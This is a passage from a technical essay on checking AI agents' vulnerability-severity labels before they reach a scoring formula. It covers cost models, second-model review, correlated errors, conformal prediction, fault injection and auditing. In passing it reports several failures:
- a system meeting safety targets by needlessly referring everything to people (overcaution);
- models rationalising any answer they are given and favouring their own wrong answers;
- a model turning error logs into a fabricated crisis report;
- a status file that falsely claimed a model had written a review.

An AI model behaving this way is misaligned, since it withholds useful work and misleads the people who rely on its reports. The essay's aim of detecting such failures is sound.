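If a better agent gets only 10 of the 1,000 forms wrong, the same rule catches 4 of them and stops about 20 correct ones, so five out of six halts are false alarms. The Maat study's 37% false-alarm figure therefore can't be carried over to a working pipeline, where no defects are planted and errors are probably rarer.

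Adding rules also adds false alarms. Five rules that each independently stop 2% of correct forms together stop 9.6%, or about 91 of the 950. A company can keep this number down by counting each rule's halts and false alarms separately, which the fixed identifiers make easier. Song also recommends a limit on needless refusals, so that a system can't meet its safety targets by sending everything to a person.

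### When a gate is worth its cost

An even mix of catches and false alarms may be a bargain or a waste, depending on what each costs. Let *L* be the average cost of a wrong form that reaches the queue, *H* the cost of having a person deal with a halted form, *D* the extra cost of delaying a correct one, and *k* the cost per form of running the gate and keeping the contract up to date. If the person always settles a halted form correctly, the expected cost per form is

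```
without the gate:  w × L
with the gate:     w × (1 − d) × L + w × d × H + (1 − w) × a × (H + D) + k
```

The gate is worth its cost when the second line is smaller than the first, which simplifies to

```
w × d × (L − H)  >  (1 − w) × a × (H + D) + k
```

The left side is the loss the gate prevents by catching errors, and the right side is the burden of its false alarms and maintenance.

This example uses the 1,000 forms above and invented prices. A wrong form costs €400 on average, mostly in engineers' time. Dealing with a halted form costs €20, delaying a correct one costs another €10, and the gate's upkeep costs €300 per 1,000 forms. Catching 20 wrong forms saves 20 × (€400 − €20) = €7,600. The 19 false alarms cost 19 × (€20 + €10) = €570, and adding upkeep brings the right side to €870. The gate therefore saves a net €6,730, and it would break even if a wrong form cost €63.50 on average.

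That average has to describe the errors the rule catches. Suppose that only 2 of the 20 caught errors would have changed what the engineers did. The other 18 make no difference, as when a false "local" lowers a score from 6.5 to 5.5 but leaves it at Medium. If the 2 errors would have cost €400 each and the rest nothing, the average falls to €40. The catches then save 20 × €20 = €400, and the gate loses €470. A rule such as R03b could fail this test while R03a passes it, so it makes sense to do the calculation for each rule separately.

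The result can also depend on how quickly someone opens the halted forms. If they wait for weeks and each delayed correct report costs €400 instead of €10, the right side rises to 19 × €420 + €300 = €8,280. The gate then costs more than the €7,600 it saves, even though it halts the same forms. The last column of the Maat table is close to this case because it counts each unexplained halt as lost work. Diverting a form to a person who answers the same day avoids most of the cost of delay.

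The company can estimate these quantities before it lets the gate stop anything. Elina recommends running a new contract in warning mode, where the program records what it would have halted but lets the work continue. Someone can then check the recorded forms and count the catches and false alarms. To find *d*, that person also has to check a sample of the forms that raised no warning, because those include the errors the rules miss.

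## Checking the label against its source, a second model or a person

Written rules miss the false C:H on report 4127 if the agent overlooked what the attacker's account could already read. Finding the error then requires evidence from outside the form, which can come from the report, a second model, the sender or a person. Each of these checks takes more work than a written rule and sometimes lets a wrong label through.

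### Quoting the passage behind a label

Searching the report for each copied sentence catches invented evidence, but not a real sentence that fails to justify the label. In the user study by Pan and colleagues, security practitioners rated the evidence the model gave for each label. When the model's label differed from the NVD's, they rated the evidence about as factual as when the labels matched, but less relevant and less complete. Most of that evidence would probably have passed a search for the copied sentence.

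So a second test has to check whether the quoted sentence supports the label. A checking model gets the sentence, FIRST's definition and the permitted values, and lists every value that the sentence allows. The form goes to a person unless the agent's label is the only value on the list.

The checking model shouldn't see the agent's label, because a model can justify whichever answer it is given. One model in the same study assessed CVE-2023-1609, a stored cross-site scripting flaw, and chose "unchanged" for scope because a single application managed both the server and the page. When the researchers gave it "changed" as the answer, it cited evidence for that from the same report.

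A sentence can also mislead out of context. Suppose the agent supports C:H on report 4127 with "the attacker can then read and rewrite every record". That sentence supports C:H on its own, but another sentence elsewhere in the report, about what the account could read beforehand, refutes it. The checking model therefore also needs the whole report and an instruction to look for passages that count against the label.

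Sometimes the report doesn't contain the decisive fact. The report behind CVE-2024-46958 describes a program that changes folder permissions during synchronisation, which fits "local", "adjacent" and "network" about equally well. Anyone who knows the program is a cloud storage client will choose "network". Pan and colleagues give their model a summary of each affected project for this reason, and without it the F1 score for severity fell from 0.672 to 0.646. A text search also can't find a quotation in a screenshot, and 24% of their 6,446 reports contain screenshots. If another model describes the screenshot first, the agent can quote the description accurately and repeat any mistake in it.

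The checking model also makes mistakes about whether the source supports a label. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) examined leading models' errors by hand and found two main kinds. The models either accepted partial evidence as full proof or added requirements that weren't in the written criteria. On a vulnerability form, the first mistake would be to accept "the victim downloads a file" as proof of a network attack, and the second would be to reject the label "network" because the report doesn't name a port.

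Evidence takes fairly little time and money to produce. Pan and colleagues' system takes about 26 seconds to process a report with a screenshot and code, including producing the labels and their justification. Finding similar past vulnerabilities to show the analyst takes another 85 seconds and costs about three cents. These figures don't include checking the evidence.

### Two classifications of the same report

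The company can have a second model classify the report from scratch rather than check the first agent's reasoning. A program then compares the two forms field by field and sends any disagreement to a person, because a disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong.

When a field has only two possible labels, as scope does, two models that are both wrong always give the same label. Suppose each model is wrong on 5% of cases. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of cases. If the second model repeats 60% of the first one's errors, both are wrong on 0.05 × 0.60 = 3% of cases.

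| Share of all cases | Independent errors | Second model repeats 60% |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 90.25% | 93% |
| Only the first wrong | 4.75% | 2% |
| Only the second wrong | 4.75% | 2% |
| Both wrong, so they agree | 0.25% | 3% |
| Disagreements | 9.5% | 4% |

If the two models' errors are independent, comparing their labels exposes 4.75 of the first model's 5 percentage points of error. If the models share 3 of those points, the comparison exposes only the other 2, because both models give the same wrong label in the shared cases. Sharing errors also raises their rate of agreement from 90.5% to 96%, so a high rate can mean that both models are accurate or that both make the same mistakes.

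More generally, if the models err at rates *e₁* and *e₂* and both give the same wrong label at rate *s*, then on a two-label field

```
disagreements       = e₁ + e₂ − 2s
first model's errors exposed = e₁ − s
```

When the models are equally accurate, the second model is wrong in half of the disagreements. That share is much larger when the second model is weaker. If the first model errs on 5% of cases and the second errs independently on 20%, they disagree on 23% of cases, made up of 4% where the first is wrong and 19% where the second is. The comparison catches more errors when a field has more than two labels, because the models can then disagree even when both are wrong.

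### How often language models share their errors

How well a second model works as a check depends on how often it gives the same wrong label when the first model is wrong. Researchers have measured shared errors in several ways, but most of the published percentages measure something else.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used multiple-choice answers from two public leaderboards, HELM and HuggingFace. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) tested 38 models on ten benchmarks, including the science test GPQA-Diamond. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) used multiple-choice legal questions, and *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) compared models from six laboratories on questions whose evidence was hard to find. The rubric study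 described above also counted errors shared among Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7.

| Study | Cases in the denominator | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, HELM | both models wrong | same wrong answer | 60% (33% by chance) |
| same, HuggingFace | both models wrong | same wrong answer | 42% (13% by chance) |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | models that got the question wrong | same wrong answer | 87% |
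| Tieman and Markou, four pairs on GPQA-Diamond | at least one of the two wrong | both give the same wrong answer | 2% to 47% |
| *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* | errors of the compared models | overlap of the error sets | 16% and 21% |
| *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* | all questions | correlation in being right or wrong | 0.21 |

The 60% from HELM measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, so it differs from the 60% in the worked example. It leaves out every case where the second model was right and a comparison would catch the error. If the second model errs on half of the first model's mistakes and gives the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, it repeats 30% of the first model's mistakes. On a two-label field, this measure would always be 100% because only one wrong answer is possible. The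 87% has the same limitation.

The results for cases where at least one model was wrong are easier to convert. For two equally accurate models with a rate of *r*, the share of the first one's errors that the second repeats lies between *r* and 2*r*/(1 + *r*). If the models in each pair were about equally accurate, the most similar of the four pairs repeated 47% to 63% of each other's errors, and the least similar repeated 2% to 4%. The 60% in the example is near the top of the range for the most similar pair. If the rubric study defines overlap as shared errors divided by all errors made by either model, the same conversion gives about 28% and 34% for three recent leading models.

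The correlation of 0.21 is the least certain number in the table. It comes from a provisional scoring, and its size changed with the grader, although it was positive under both gradings.

Evidence from CVSS itself is less encouraging. Jafarikhah and colleagues found that GPT-5 was wrong on 32% of availability labels and that all six of their models were wrong on 28.7%. If both figures cover the same entries, the other five models were all wrong in about nine out of ten cases where GPT-5 was, though not necessarily with the same wrong label. Scope has only two possible values, so models that get it wrong always give the same answer. Each of the three models that Pan and colleagues tested without examples misjudged the scope of at least 61 of 72 cross-site scripting flaws, so any two of them must have agreed on the wrong answer at least 50 times.

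Adding more models and taking a vote doesn't solve this. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the Colombian legal questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of questions, but voting provided no way to tell which answer was right.

Models from different companies can still make the same errors. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company share more errors, but so do more accurate models, even across companies. Tieman and Markou measured the difference between models more directly, by compressing two models' answers to open questions together to see how much the answers had in common beyond their mix of characters. Pairs with the least in common showed about half as much shared failure beyond chance as pairs with the most (0.086 against 0.167), but the relationship across all pairs was weak (rank correlation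 −0.216). A company with a few hundred checked reports can skip these proxies and count how often its two candidate models give the same wrong label.

### Two answers from one wrong definition

Two classifiers built on unrelated models can still make the same mistake if both were given the same wrong instructions. Rovai (2026), in *Independent Verification Paths Are Not Independent*, documents a case that involved no classifying agent. A pipeline compared two public catalogues of satellites and other objects in space. It computed seven counts twice, once with a Python program and once with database queries, and reported that every pair agreed, but three of the counts were wrong. One was the number of objects that one catalogue listed as still in orbit and the other listed as no longer in orbit. The pipeline counted 932, while the best later estimate was 220.

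Both programs worked correctly from the same misreading. They imported the same list of status codes for objects that were gone, and treated every other code as "in orbit". Some of the codes missing from that list marked events such as docking, which end one phase of a flight but don't indicate where the object is now.

Rovai then asked three Claude models to write a second check for that count, in 75 trials. Some prompts demanded independence, some forbade shared code, and some included the catalogue's definitions. The new program returned 932 in 72 of the 75 trials, including 29 of the 30 with the definitions in the prompt. All the prompts contained the original program, which probably matters, since the models seem to have kept its logic and renamed its parts. The experiment covers one task and one family of models, so it doesn't establish a general rate.

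In the vulnerability pipeline, two agents that both used the outdated CVSS 3.0 definitions would agree in the same way. Before relying on a comparison, the company should list everything the two classifiers share, including definitions, worked examples and any program that shortens the email. It should then compare each item with its original. Rovai's experience suggests doing this more than once, because the first correction of the satellite count still involved a misreading of two codes, even though it relied on the catalogue's documentation.

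### A second model as reviewer

A second model can also review the finished form instead of filling in its own. This is less independent, because the reviewer starts from an existing answer. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge answers to questions about medical images. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than those of other models, even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each model was.

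*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared reviewers on 30 pieces of work by Claude Opus 4.6 (code, tutorials and presentation scripts), each with five planted errors. Two fresh reviews by the same model found 64 of the 150 errors (42.7%). One fresh review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 together found 85 (56.7%).

Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did nearly as well as the mixed pair, so the benefit may not come from mixing models. On the 29 items where the two could be compared, the GPT-5.4 reviews found 76 of 145 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be chance. GPT-5.4 may simply be the better reviewer. Song also documents weaknesses in the data. Nobody can check the same-model records against the model's raw output, and three rounds of same-model review found 56, 37 and 29 errors, so the result depends heavily on which rounds are paired. Even the best pair missed 65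 of the 150 errors.

Reviewers also raise false alarms. Only about 29% of GPT-5.4's findings matched a planted error, though some of the rest may have been real, unplanted defects. Telling a reviewer to look hard for mistakes can make this worse. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026), models given prompts tuned to detect errors rejected up to 37.3% of correct proofs. At that rate, a reviewer checking 1,000 forms, 50 of them wrong, would reject about 354 correct ones. Even if it caught all 50 wrong forms, only about one in eight of its alarms would be justified.

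### Asking the sender

Sometimes the sender has the missing fact but left it off the form. A program at the handoff can ask for it, which a scoring formula can't do. Lin and colleagues, whose classification of message errors came up earlier, built such a program, called AgentAsk. It reads each message between two agents and decides whether to ask a question, which agent to ask, and what to say. AgentAsk is a small language model, Qwen-3-4B. They first trained it on examples from a stronger model, then used reinforcement learning to reward questions that resolved the issue and penalise repeated ones.

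The researchers added AgentAsk, a small module that asks questions, to four existing multi-agent systems and tested them on school and competition mathematics, general knowledge and programming. Average accuracy rose by 3.29 to 3.45 percentage points with AgentAsk, and by 4.40 to 4.69 points when GPT-5 asked the questions instead. (The paper's abstract gives 4.69 as AgentAsk's best result, but the results show that GPT-5 achieved it.) AgentAsk was much cheaper. On the school mathematics test, it added 8% to one system's running time and 4.9% to its cost, while GPT-5 added 29% and 34%.

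Asking more often didn't help. When Lin and colleagues removed the penalty for repeated questions, accuracy on a programming test fell from 83.55% to 81.34% and running time increased.

The module's success depended on what was wrong with the message. One question resolved 82.5% of cases in which the sender had left something out and 75.4% of those with corrupted content. The rate fell to 58.3% when the agents meant different things by the same name, and to 49.5% when the sender lacked the ability to do the task. "Resolved" appears to mean that no further question was necessary, so a confident wrong answer could count. The accuracy gains are better evidence that the questions helped, but they come from tasks where the receiving agent could use the answer to change its reasoning. Nobody has shown the same gain for a label that is fed into a formula.

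For report 4127, a useful question would be "What could this account read before the attack?", because the agent has to look in the report for the answer. If asked "Are you sure about C:H?", the agent might just defend the label or drop it without new evidence. If the report doesn't contain the answer, the agent should say so rather than guess again, and the company can ask the customer who sent the report.

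### Referring the case to a person

The other checks all eventually send some cases to a person, so their value depends on how well that person recognises a plausible error. The user study by Pan and colleagues offers some direct evidence. Eight practitioners with three to five years' experience saw the report, the model's label, its reasoning and similar past vulnerabilities, then chose a value for each metric themselves.

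Of the 36 labels that differed from the NVD's, the practitioners changed 12 to the NVD's value. Another 18 are the doubtful cases mentioned earlier, which leaves six clear misses. The practitioners corrected a third of the wrong labels if the doubtful cases are counted as wrong, or two thirds if they are excluded.

Pan and colleagues conclude that the model is unlikely to mislead analysts, but that seems too strong a conclusion from a result that ranges from 33% to 67%. The study had no group that worked without the model's answer, so it can't show whether the answer influenced anyone. People often follow a machine's suggestion when they would have decided differently on their own, a tendency known as automation bias. A well-written justification for the wrong label might strengthen that tendency.

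A person, like a reviewing agent, can change correct labels to wrong ones. If 95% of labels are right and the reviewer corrects a third of the wrong ones, the review does more harm than good once the reviewer changes more than 1.75% of the correct ones. Referring only doubtful cases raises that limit, because a larger share of those labels is wrong.

The company can have the reviewer label the disputed field before seeing the agent's answer, so that the answer has less influence. The screen would show the report, the definition and a factual question, such as what the account could read before the attack. Labeling the field takes longer than clicking "approve". When Pan and colleagues had two experts judge the evidence for 400 labels, the experts spent 56 person-hours in total, or about four minutes each per label. At that speed, one reviewer would need six to seven hours for the 95 disagreements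 per 1,000 cases in the example with independent errors.

### Letting the agent decline

An agent can prevent some problems by abstaining, which means returning "cannot determine" instead of a label. The form must permit that value, but even then the agent may not use it.

Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested three small Qwen3 models in English and Korean. The models had to choose among ten software tools or answer "None" when no tool suited the request. Lee compared free answers with constrained decoding that allowed only the ten tool names and "None". The constraint reduced correct refusals in four of the six combinations of model and language, by as much as 29.5 percentage points, and clearly increased them in none. But it helped the models pick the right tool when there was one.

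Adding "cannot determine" to the list doesn't ensure that a model will choose it. Part of the loss came from giving the model only one line to answer, with no room to explain first. The largest model tested had four billion parameters, and bigger ones may behave differently. The result is another reason to let the classifying agent reason freely before it chooses from the constrained labels, and to test it with reports that don't contain the answer.

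### Confidence and the threshold for referral

Abstention gives only a yes or no, while a confidence score between 0 and 1 would let the company decide how much doubt to tolerate. The score could be the probability the model assigns to the label, a percentage the model writes when asked how confident it is, or the share of repeated runs that return the same label.

Such a number is calibrated if it matches how often the labels are right, so that about 80% of labels with 80% confidence are correct. If it is calibrated, the company can use its costs to set the threshold for referral. With the earlier invented prices of €20 to deal with a referred form and €400 for a wrong one, referral is cheaper than accepting the label when (1 − *p*) × €400 is more than €20, so when confidence *p* is below 95%. If the model writes "95%" on labels that are right only 80% of the time, the company accepts an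 expected loss of €80 per form to save €20.

Confidence scores can be poorly calibrated and still useful, as long as wrong labels tend to get lower scores. Suppose an agent makes 50 errors in 1,000 labels, and 34 of those errors are among the 200 labels with the lowest confidence. People reviewing those 200 labels could catch up to 68% of the errors. If confidence were unrelated to correctness, the 200 labels would contain about 10 errors.

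The probability of the label is a less reliable check when the model reasons first, because it depends on the text the model has just written. After "the attacker can read every record, so the impact is high", the label "high" is almost certain to follow, whether or not the reasoning was sound. Repeated runs avoid this to some extent because the reasoning can differ each time. But if the model misreads the report in the same way on every run, the runs will agree perfectly despite the error.

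None of the studies discussed so far shows whether a current model's stated confidence in a CVSS label is reliable enough for a threshold, but some related results give reason for caution. Feng and colleagues saw models note that a report was incomplete and still choose the more severe label, so an expressed doubt need not affect the answer. In Song's experiment, reviewers from other model families rated 70.0% of their correct findings as major or critical, but also 54.7% of their false ones. That rating, which measures severity rather than confidence, was a weak guide to which findings deserved attention. Statistics on the wording take little compute but are no substitute, since Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), in *The Surprising Universality of LLM Outputs*, expect their own score to do no better than chance on reasoning errors phrased in suitable vocabulary.

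A company can test whether its own agent's confidence scores are accurate by sorting a sample of checked labels by confidence and counting the errors in each group. Until it does, it doesn't know whether labels marked "95%" are right about 95% of the time.

### Sets of labels with a stated coverage

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that uses a model's confidence numbers to produce a set of labels instead of a single one. The set is guaranteed to contain the correct label in at least a chosen share of cases, called the coverage, even if the confidence numbers aren't calibrated.

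Suppose the company wants 99% coverage for the confidentiality field. A lower figure such as 95% would gain little if the agent's single label is already right that often. In its simplest form, the method works as follows:

1. People establish the correct label for 199 past reports that played no part in building the agent.
2. For each report, a program computes 1 minus the confidence that the agent gave to the correct label. A high result means that the truth surprised the agent.
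3. The program sorts the results and takes number ⌈(199 + 1) × 0.99⌉ = 198, counting from the smallest. Suppose it is 0.85.
4. For a new report, the set contains every label with a confidence of at least 1 − 0.85 = 0.15.

If the agent gives "none" 0.72, "high" 0.20 and "low" 0.08, the set is {none, high}.

The guarantee comes from a counting argument. If nothing distinguishes the new report from the 199 old ones, its result is equally likely to take any of the 200 places when all the results are put in order. The chance that it is among the first 198 is 198/200, or 99%, and in those cases the correct label is in the set. An agent whose confidence is unrelated to whether its labels are correct still gets 99% coverage, but its sets contain nearly every label and nearly every case goes to a person.

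The assumption behind "nothing distinguishes it" is called exchangeability, which means the reports could have arrived in any order without changing the probabilities. A new model version, a new product or a change from edited descriptions to raw emails can violate this assumption. The choice of past reports can too, because if the 199 are only those that people happened to review, they are probably harder than average and the guarantee doesn't apply to the rest.

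Coverage is also an average, so it can be lower for some kinds of report. If one report in ten is urgent, the sets could contain the correct label for every ordinary report but only 90% of the urgent ones, and overall coverage would still be 99%. A separate cut-off for each correct label can address this, but it needs enough checked examples of each. With 99% coverage in each of eight fields, the company can count on all eight sets to contain the correct label only 92% of the time. If the people who labelled the 199 reports shared a mistaken definition, the coverage guarantee applies to their mistaken labels.

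### From a set of labels to a decision

The CVSS formula takes one label per field, so a small program has to run it once for each combination of labels in the sets. The scores below are for the flaw in the record-keeping application, as worked out earlier. The threshold for urgent treatment is 7.0.

| Field in doubt | Labels in the set | Scores | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | network, local | 6.5, 5.5 | next scheduled release |
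| Attack vector | all four | 6.5, 5.7, 5.5, 4.3 | next scheduled release |
| Confidentiality | none, high | 6.5, 8.1 | refer to a person |
| Both | network or local; none or high | 6.5, 5.5, 8.1, 7.1 | refer to a person, about confidentiality only |

In the first row, the agent can't establish whether the flaw is local, but the answer doesn't affect this decision. In the second row, it could abstain on the attack vector because every permitted value leads to Medium. A company that works through its queue in strict order of score would still need to determine the attack vector.

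Scores of 6.5 and 8.1 lie on opposite sides of the threshold, so the program can't decide between them. It shouldn't average them either, because no candidate label produces the average of 7.3, and that score counts as High even though the agent rates "none" as more likely.

In the last row, both scores with C:N are below 7.0 and both with C:H are above it. The attack vector makes no difference to the decision, so the reviewer has one question to answer instead of two. The program can work this out and put it in the message:

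```
report      4127
C           none or high
other       one label each
scores      6.5 or 8.1      threshold 7.0
decision    refer
question    What could this account read before the attack?
```

If only the confidentiality field is uncertain and its sets have 99% coverage, the program puts at most 1% of all reports on the wrong side of the threshold without referral, because it can make that error only when the set lacks the correct label. The error rate can be higher among the reports it doesn't refer, because there are fewer of them. If the program refers 600 of 1,000 reports, up to 10 of the other 400 could be wrong, which is 2.5%.

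## Testing the handoff, watching it and repairing past scores

Before release, a company can test the checks between the classifying agent and the CVSS formula by sending wrong labels through on purpose and counting how many the checks stop. This technique is called error injection or fault injection.

### Injecting permitted wrong labels

The test needs a set of reports whose correct labels people have already established. It then has four steps:

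1. A small program between the agent and the first check sends each correct form through unchanged.
2. The program sends the form through again with one label replaced by a wrong but permitted value, such as C:H for C:N.
3. It writes every replacement to a separate file that the checks can't read.
4. Someone compares this file with the checks' logs and counts which check stopped which form, and why.

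*When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) describes an injector that keeps a separate record of this kind. The tool in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) also stores matching traces of the normal and altered runs, but users have to compare them by hand.

With invented numbers, the result might look like this:

| Form sent | Number | Stopped by a written rule | Stopped by comparison with the report | Not stopped |
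|---|---|---|---|---|
| C:H for C:N | 100 | 10 | 20 | 70 |
| AV:L for AV:N | 100 | 55 | 35 | 10 |
| unchanged | 200 | 3 | 9 | 188 |

The last row gives a false-alarm rate of 6%. Without that rate, a gate that stopped every form would look perfect. A stop should also count as a catch only if the stated reason points to the replaced label. Otherwise a false alarm can be counted as a catch, as happened in Elina's first scoring of Maat.

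The checks caught 60% of the injected errors, but the test used equal numbers of the two types of mistake. If the agent in use makes nine C:H mistakes for every false "local", the same checks would catch only 36%.

Injected errors can also be too easy to catch. If the program changes C:N to C:H but leaves the copied sentence that supported C:N, a check can spot the mismatch. An agent that misreads a report usually picks a sentence that fits its mistake, so the program should also change the supporting fields, leaving only the original report untouched. Replaying the agent's own past mistakes is even more realistic.

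### What large injection experiments found

In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran small agent teams more than 29,000 times across 100 tasks. Their program altered messages after the sender wrote them and before the receiver read them. Messages in unaltered runs passed through the same program, so the two sets of runs differed only in the fault. They also checked that each fault had arrived, and excluded 318 of the 16,200 planned faults because the run ended before the targeted message.

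Of the 8,335 failed runs with complete detection records, 20.7% were silent. When the last message before the decision was missing or late, no failure was silent. The silent share was 26.3% when the message arrived with altered meaning and 76.2% when it arrived without some of its required content. The study counts a run as failed if the required evidence didn't arrive, even if the answer was right, so these percentages don't cover only wrong answers.

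*AgentCheck* (2026) reports a similar contrast for faults in an agent's tool responses. Averaged over five agent configurations, agents passed 4.2 to 5.2 of 10 runs with each data-quality fault, and 7.8 to 10 with each tool failure or security fault.

Such figures don't transfer well from one task to another. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, altered meaning made 99.6% of runs fail on shopping tasks but only 3.1% on programming tasks, with the same team layout. The layout mattered too, as teams that sent the deciding agent the evidence by a second, unaltered route succeeded in 53.0% of faulted runs, compared with 3.3% and 3.2% for the two layouts without that route. A company therefore has to test its own pipeline, and its checks should get the original report by a route that bypasses the classifying agent.

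When a check misses an injected error, the team also needs to know whether the check had the contradicting evidence in time. *SSCBench* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,191 runs of customer service agents with injected faults. In one example, a tool reports that it has changed a flight although the booking is unchanged. In one run, the agent reads the booking before telling the customer about the change, and in another it reads the booking only afterwards. In 44 runs, the agent relied on the false information and the contradicting evidence appeared at some point, but it appeared before the first use in only 17. Counting all 44 as cases of ignored evidence would wrongly include 27 in which the agent hadn't yet seen it. In the vulnerability pipeline, the team likewise needs to distinguish a check that misread the report from one that received it after the score had gone out.

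### Why component tests are not enough

A developer can test the agent against reports with known labels and the formula against vectors with known scores. Both tests can pass while the pipeline produces wrong scores, for example when the agent's reference labels follow the CVSS 3.0 definitions and the formula follows 3.1. Neither test runs the code between the agent and the formula, such as a parser that takes the first label in a reply or a step that fills missing fields with a default value.

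*When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) describes a test suite for a personal-assistant system in daily use. The suite built its inputs with a heading style that the real sending program never produced. All 12 tests passed, while the live system sent three messages instead of four.

Sending a malformed message doesn't test whether wrong labels are caught either, only whether the schema check works. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a handbook, lists separate injection tests for malformed messages and factually wrong outputs. The receiver should return an error for the malformed message, and a reviewing agent should reject the wrong output.

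Injecting faults also shows whether a check runs at all. For months, 67 of the 827 automated checks in Wu's system ran empty code and passed, because the program read their instructions from the wrong field. Wu discovered this when a new check failed to detect a violation that Wu had deliberately caused to test it.

### An incident in a running system

One of Wu's incidents closely resembles an unvalidated handoff, although it involved false text rather than a wrong label and a score. Every night, the assistant collected signals from about 290 notes, and a language model looked for connections between them. A faulty character in one text cut a request short, and the server returned an error. A logging function wrote that error to the same channel as the results, so the next stage received "HTTP Error 400: Bad JSON" instead of signals.

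The model turned these error messages into an analysis of a crisis at Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The system sent this analysis to the user as a routine digest, and no detector fired. The most important repair was to send log messages to a separate channel.

Wu documented 22 silent incidents over eight weeks in a system with 4,286 unit tests. A person reading the system's output found roughly 70% of them. The tests found almost none, partly because an incident they caught early would not have counted as silent. The evidence comes from one system, and its owner and an AI assistant classified the incidents without independent reviewers. Still, it is a good reason to have people regularly read finished forms, including those that triggered no alarm.

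### Drawing an audit sample

In an audit, people establish the correct labels for a random sample of forms and compare them with the agent's. Suppose they check 300 forms and find no errors. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

```
(1 − p)^300 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) = 0.0099, or about 1%
```

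If a test finds no errors, the upper bound on the error rate is roughly 3 divided by the number of forms, so showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 forms without an error. One error in 300 forms raises the bound to about 1.6%.

The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every error. If they notice only half, the bound for 300 clean forms doubles to about 2%. This is a realistic concern, because practitioners in the study by Pan and colleagues left many wrong labels unchanged. Audits also take time. Experts in that study needed four minutes per label, and at that rate checking all eight labels on 300 forms takes 160 hours.

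A simple random sample is inefficient if errors gather in a small class. In this invented example, the agent has labelled 10,000 flaws, and 30% of its "physical" labels are wrong:

| Assigned attack vector | Forms | Wrong | Errors expected in a random 300 | Errors expected with 150 from each row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| physical | 200 | 60 | 1.8 | 45 |
| any other | 9,800 | 49 | 1.5 | 0.75 |

A random sample contains about six "physical" forms and has a 16% chance of including none of the wrong ones. Sampling by assigned label finds about 46 errors instead of three, enough to see what they have in common.

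The raw error rate in the second sample is about 15%, which is far too high for the pipeline as a whole. To correct it, the auditors weight each class by its real size:

```
(200 × 0.30 + 9,800 × 0.005) / 10,000 = 1.09%
```

The weighted estimate is about as precise as one from a simple random sample of 300, so in this case the auditors find the extra errors without losing precision. Sampling by assigned label finds flaws that the agent wrongly called "physical", but it helps much less with physical flaws that the agent called "local", because those are in the large class. To find them, the auditors could sample by something the agent didn't decide, such as the product, and take more reports about hardware.

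### Watching the distribution of labels

Between audits, a program can count how often the agent assigns each label and raise an alarm when a label's share changes. In the 1,000-report example, the agent labelled 14% of reports urgent. By chance alone, the monthly share would mostly fall between about 11.8% and 16.2%. If a new model version mislabelled 8% of ordinary reports instead of 5%, the share would rise to 16.7% and trigger the alarm. If it mislabelled 6%, the share would rise only to 14.9%, which is within the range expected by chance.

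The chart can't reveal an error that has been there since launch. If an agent has always labelled too many flaws C:H, the line is steady and the inflated share looks normal. Mistakes in opposite directions can also cancel out. A real change in the share isn't necessarily an error, because the company may have released a product with more serious flaws.

To tell these apart, the company can keep a fixed set of reports with established labels and run the agent on it every week. If the agent's labels for those reports change, the agent has changed. If they stay the same while the live distribution moves, the incoming reports are more likely the cause. The fixed set can also expose an error that has been there since launch, because the company knows the correct labels.

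Counting rows can catch some other valid but wrong data. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that applies fixed rules after every agent's step. If an agent accidentally combines every row of one table with every row of another, the result is a valid table with plausible column names, but the number of rows reveals the mistake. A wrong CVSS label doesn't change the number of forms, so counting helps only with lost, duplicated or merged reports.

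### What to record at each handoff

An alarm or an audit shows that something is wrong. To find out where it went wrong, an inspector needs a record of each handoff:

```
report      4127, full text as received
labels      exploitability: AV:N AC:L PR:L UI:N
            scope and impact: S:U C:H I:H A:N
evidence    C: "the attacker can then read and rewrite every record"
reply       full text of the agent's answer
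versions    model, instructions, definitions, parser, contract, formula
checks      written rules: passed     source check: did not run
score       8.1, High
used by     repair queue, customer notice 881
```

Each line exposes or rules out a different cause. The full reply shows whether the parser picked the wrong label, the versions show whether the agent and the formula used different definitions, and the evidence shows which sentence the agent relied on. The company needs the last line when it has to correct the score. In their records of failed runs, Wang and colleagues require every entry about a step to point to a specific place in the log so that a reader can verify it.

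The surrounding program should write the record from what actually happened. In Wu's system, a weekly review job lost its connection to the language model and fell back on a simple text filter. The job still recorded in its status file that the model had written the review, because the code wrote that line every time.

The record also has to distinguish a check that found nothing from one that could not run. A backup in the same system failed for 60 days, partly because the operating system blocked the diagnostic tools. The blocked tools returned empty results, which Wu's software recorded as normal. A source check that times out should therefore never appear as "passed".

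### Tracing an error to a stage

If a pipeline saves the answer after every stage, auditors can see which stage introduced a mistake and which removed it. In *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines*, Barrak (2025) tested this with a three-stage pipeline. A planner proposed an answer, an executor worked through the problem with that proposal in view, and a critic reviewed the result. Barrak filled the roles with GPT-4o, a Claude Sonnet model and Gemini 2.5 Pro in eight combinations and gave them 673 multiple-choice questions on programming, logic and standardised tests.

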